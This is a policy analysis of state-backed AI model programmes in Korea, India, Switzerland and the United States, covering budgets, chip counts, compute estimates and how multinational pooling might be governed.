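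Elimination also damages a company's reputation. Ryu admitted to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, that elimination had "created a stigma" for the companies that lost. A start-up that later seeks private investment has to explain why the government rejected it.

Motif survived. Kim (2026) reports in *KT Processes 500 Billion AI Tokens on OpenRouter* that in December the telecom company KT was selling access to Motif 3 and six other models on an international platform. KT gave only the combined usage of all seven, so Motif's share could be tiny. Ahn Kwang-seop of Sejong University suggested judging the government's promise to build an industry by what happens to an eliminated team in the six months after it is eliminated.

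The government gave some of the contest's losers another way to take part. It chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao to run "AI for all", a free public service that is expected to launch in mid-December (The Korea Times, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*, 2026). Each consortium must use its own Korean models for at least half of its service's model use, and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30%. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) puts the 2027 budget for "AI for all" at 250 billion won, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs and serve ten million people a day. That is more than the contest had cost by September.

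This guarantees Korean developers a large audience and plenty of feedback, but it also protects them from losing customers who would prefer another service. Officials have claimed that the service performs at 90% of the level of paid foreign ones, but they have not said which services they compared it with or which tests they used.

### From competing to pooling

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 convinced the ministry that the contest was too small. The companies and experts it consulted until mid-June said that concentrating resources was the only way to keep up. The government then proposed a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, which private investors would have to match. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the rest would pay for training data. The chip budget comes to nearly $290,000 a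 chip, so it presumably also covers servers, buildings and power.

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training specialists, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The total is so close to the earlier proposal that it very probably covers the frontier project.

This time the state would buy shares, so that the public could receive part of any profit. One option is a special purpose company, a new firm set up only to run the project, which could bring the leading developers together. In parliament, an opposition member described a company with 16 trillion won (about $12 billion) of capital and asked whether it would give a monopoly to a favoured group. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, answered that officials had first planned to give the work to the contest's two finalists.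 They switched to an open call because going from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, according to 이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*.

In the contest, private teams chose how to train their models and kept them, so the state was funding AI without building it. The new company could change that if the government held enough shares to decide what the company trained and who could use the resulting models. By late October, Bae had not settled the public stake or the company's form. Other Korean developers could carry on, so the company would not be a single national project of the kind some Americans have proposed, but those developers would struggle to compete with it for chips and staff.

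Korea's stated aim is modest for a frontier project. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies and hoped to come close to China's best open models, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (안, 2026). Those Chinese models are free to download, so the cost of the Korean project has to be justified by the skills, control and protection against losing access to foreign models that it would bring. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the government should consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

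The schedule leaves little time to learn from the contest. *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to finish the last evaluation in mid-February 2027 and hopes to choose the frontier project's developers that same month.

### India and Switzerland

India spreads its support more widely. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, subsidises chips in private data centres. Approved users can rent a chip for around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. By late 2025 the mission had chosen 12 developers to support in building their own models. The first, Sarvam AI, got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. If those chips had spent the full six months on a single training run at 40% of their top speed, they could have done about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-4 needed.

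India has no knockout rounds, so a weak result doesn't publicly mark a company as a loser. But 12 developers sharing a limited supply of chips are unlikely to reach the frontier, and officials still have to decide whose subsidy to renew. If the government takes a stake in Sarvam, as Kalash says it might, taxpayers could gain if the company succeeds, but the same officials would have a reason to favour it when they next allocate chips.

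Switzerland's Apertus is an entirely public project, and its researchers used a public supercomputer, Alps, in Lugano. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters (or weights) and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. Training took about 6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $12 million to $18 million at a commercial rate of $2 to $3 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

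Apertus's makers published its training data and methods as well as its weights, which few companies do. In their tests, it roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on general language questions. It was weaker at mathematics and programming, and the Llama model was already a year old when Apertus came out. Researchers who want to trace an answer back to the data may find Apertus more useful than a stronger closed model, but a company that wants an agent to repair software would choose a different model.

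### Building together

No mid-sized economy can easily match the leading labs alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by researchers convened at Oxford University, calls such countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they pool money, computing power and talent to develop advanced AI. Natural members would include Korea, Japan, Canada, Britain, France and Germany.

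Korea's plan gives a rough idea of what countries might achieve by pooling resources. If ten countries each contributed as much public money and as many chips as Korea, they would have $35 billion and 100,000 Vera Rubins. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the numerical precision usually used for such comparisons, a Vera Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, the pooled chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 70 times the number used to train GPT-4.

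The group would also need computing power for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. If the joint project followed that pattern, its final training runs in a year would total about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. By the time such a project started, better methods would let it achieve more with the same computing power. Even so, the members would be paying for a project that trailed the leaders, and they would have to pay again for the next generation of chips.

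The members would also have to agree on who decides. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sets each member's contribution by national income but gives every member one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. That works well when a wrong decision only wastes money. Governments may not accept being outvoted on whether to release a model that can break into their networks. If each had a veto, any member could stop a dangerous release, but it could also block everything else. A sensible compromise might be to decide research and spending by majority vote and let a small minority delay a release for a fixed period.

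The members would also want jobs and data centres at home, and Europe's AI gigafactory programme suggests how strong that demand can be. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of these computing sites, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. EU governments took until January 2026 to approve the legal changes for the programme.

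One gigafactory would have about as many chips as the ten-country pool, but the programme creates computing centres for many companies and researchers without setting up a common lab or choosing a model to train. This keeps the approaches diverse and avoids the dispute over who controls the weights. It also means Europe could fill every site with customers' work and still have no frontier model.

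### A public model beside private ones

The United States has the labs that other countries lack, but some Americans want the government to build its own model to compete with the private ones without replacing them. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They say that a government that relies on a few powerful contractors loses expertise and bargaining power.

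Their point about expertise is the strongest. An official who has only read test reports can't easily tell whether a lab's explanation of a failure is plausible, or whether a safeguard costs as much as the company claims. People who have trained a large model have a much better chance. Training a model at the scale of Apertus, or somewhat above it, would expose a team to many of the problems that frontier labs face, although some appear only in the largest systems.

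A fallback supplier is less urgent while the country has several labs, as the Pentagon's quick agreement with OpenAI showed. A public model would matter more if investors abandoned the whole industry, or if every lab refused the same request. But if every lab refused to help with mass surveillance, a public model would let the government do it anyway, so Congress would need to limit the model's uses by law.

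The government could also keep a fallback without training a model. KT can serve models from Google, Nvidia and two Chinese labs as well as Korean ones, because running a model takes chips and engineers but not the original developer's help. A public computing centre could do the same with American open-weight models, but it could not improve them much without a team that knew how to train models.

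The argument about prices has a precedent in the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that Congress created in 1933. Franklin Roosevelt described it as a yardstick for judging what private utilities charged. Those utilities complained that the comparison was unfair because the TVA had cheap federal capital and paid no ordinary taxes. Private AI companies would make the same complaint about a public model. Open-weight models already put pressure on prices, since any cloud company can sell access to them. A public model would add the most pressure if open-weight models disappeared, or if security rules kept Chinese ones out of government work.

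Cost is the main objection. Judging by Korea's plan, even an attempt to reach the level of China's open models would probably take several billion dollars, but the Senate draft of November 2026 offered at most $468 million for the whole Genesis Mission. A cheaper model could train experts but would be a poor fallback. Congress might also fund one training run and then lose interest, leaving agencies with a model that nobody maintained.

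Even a government with enough money for chips would have trouble matching what researchers can earn at private labs. Most US federal salaries stop at around $200,000, while leading labs have offered some researchers many millions. Congress can make exceptions, as it did for the TVA, which sets its own pay and whose chief executive has earned about $10 million in a year. Some researchers would also accept less to do work they could publish, as the Swiss team did. But few people have run a very large training project, and hiring them away from the labs could weaken the private teams the government also relies on. Training new people would take longer, but it is a better use of public money than bidding for the same few experts because it would increase the number of experts.
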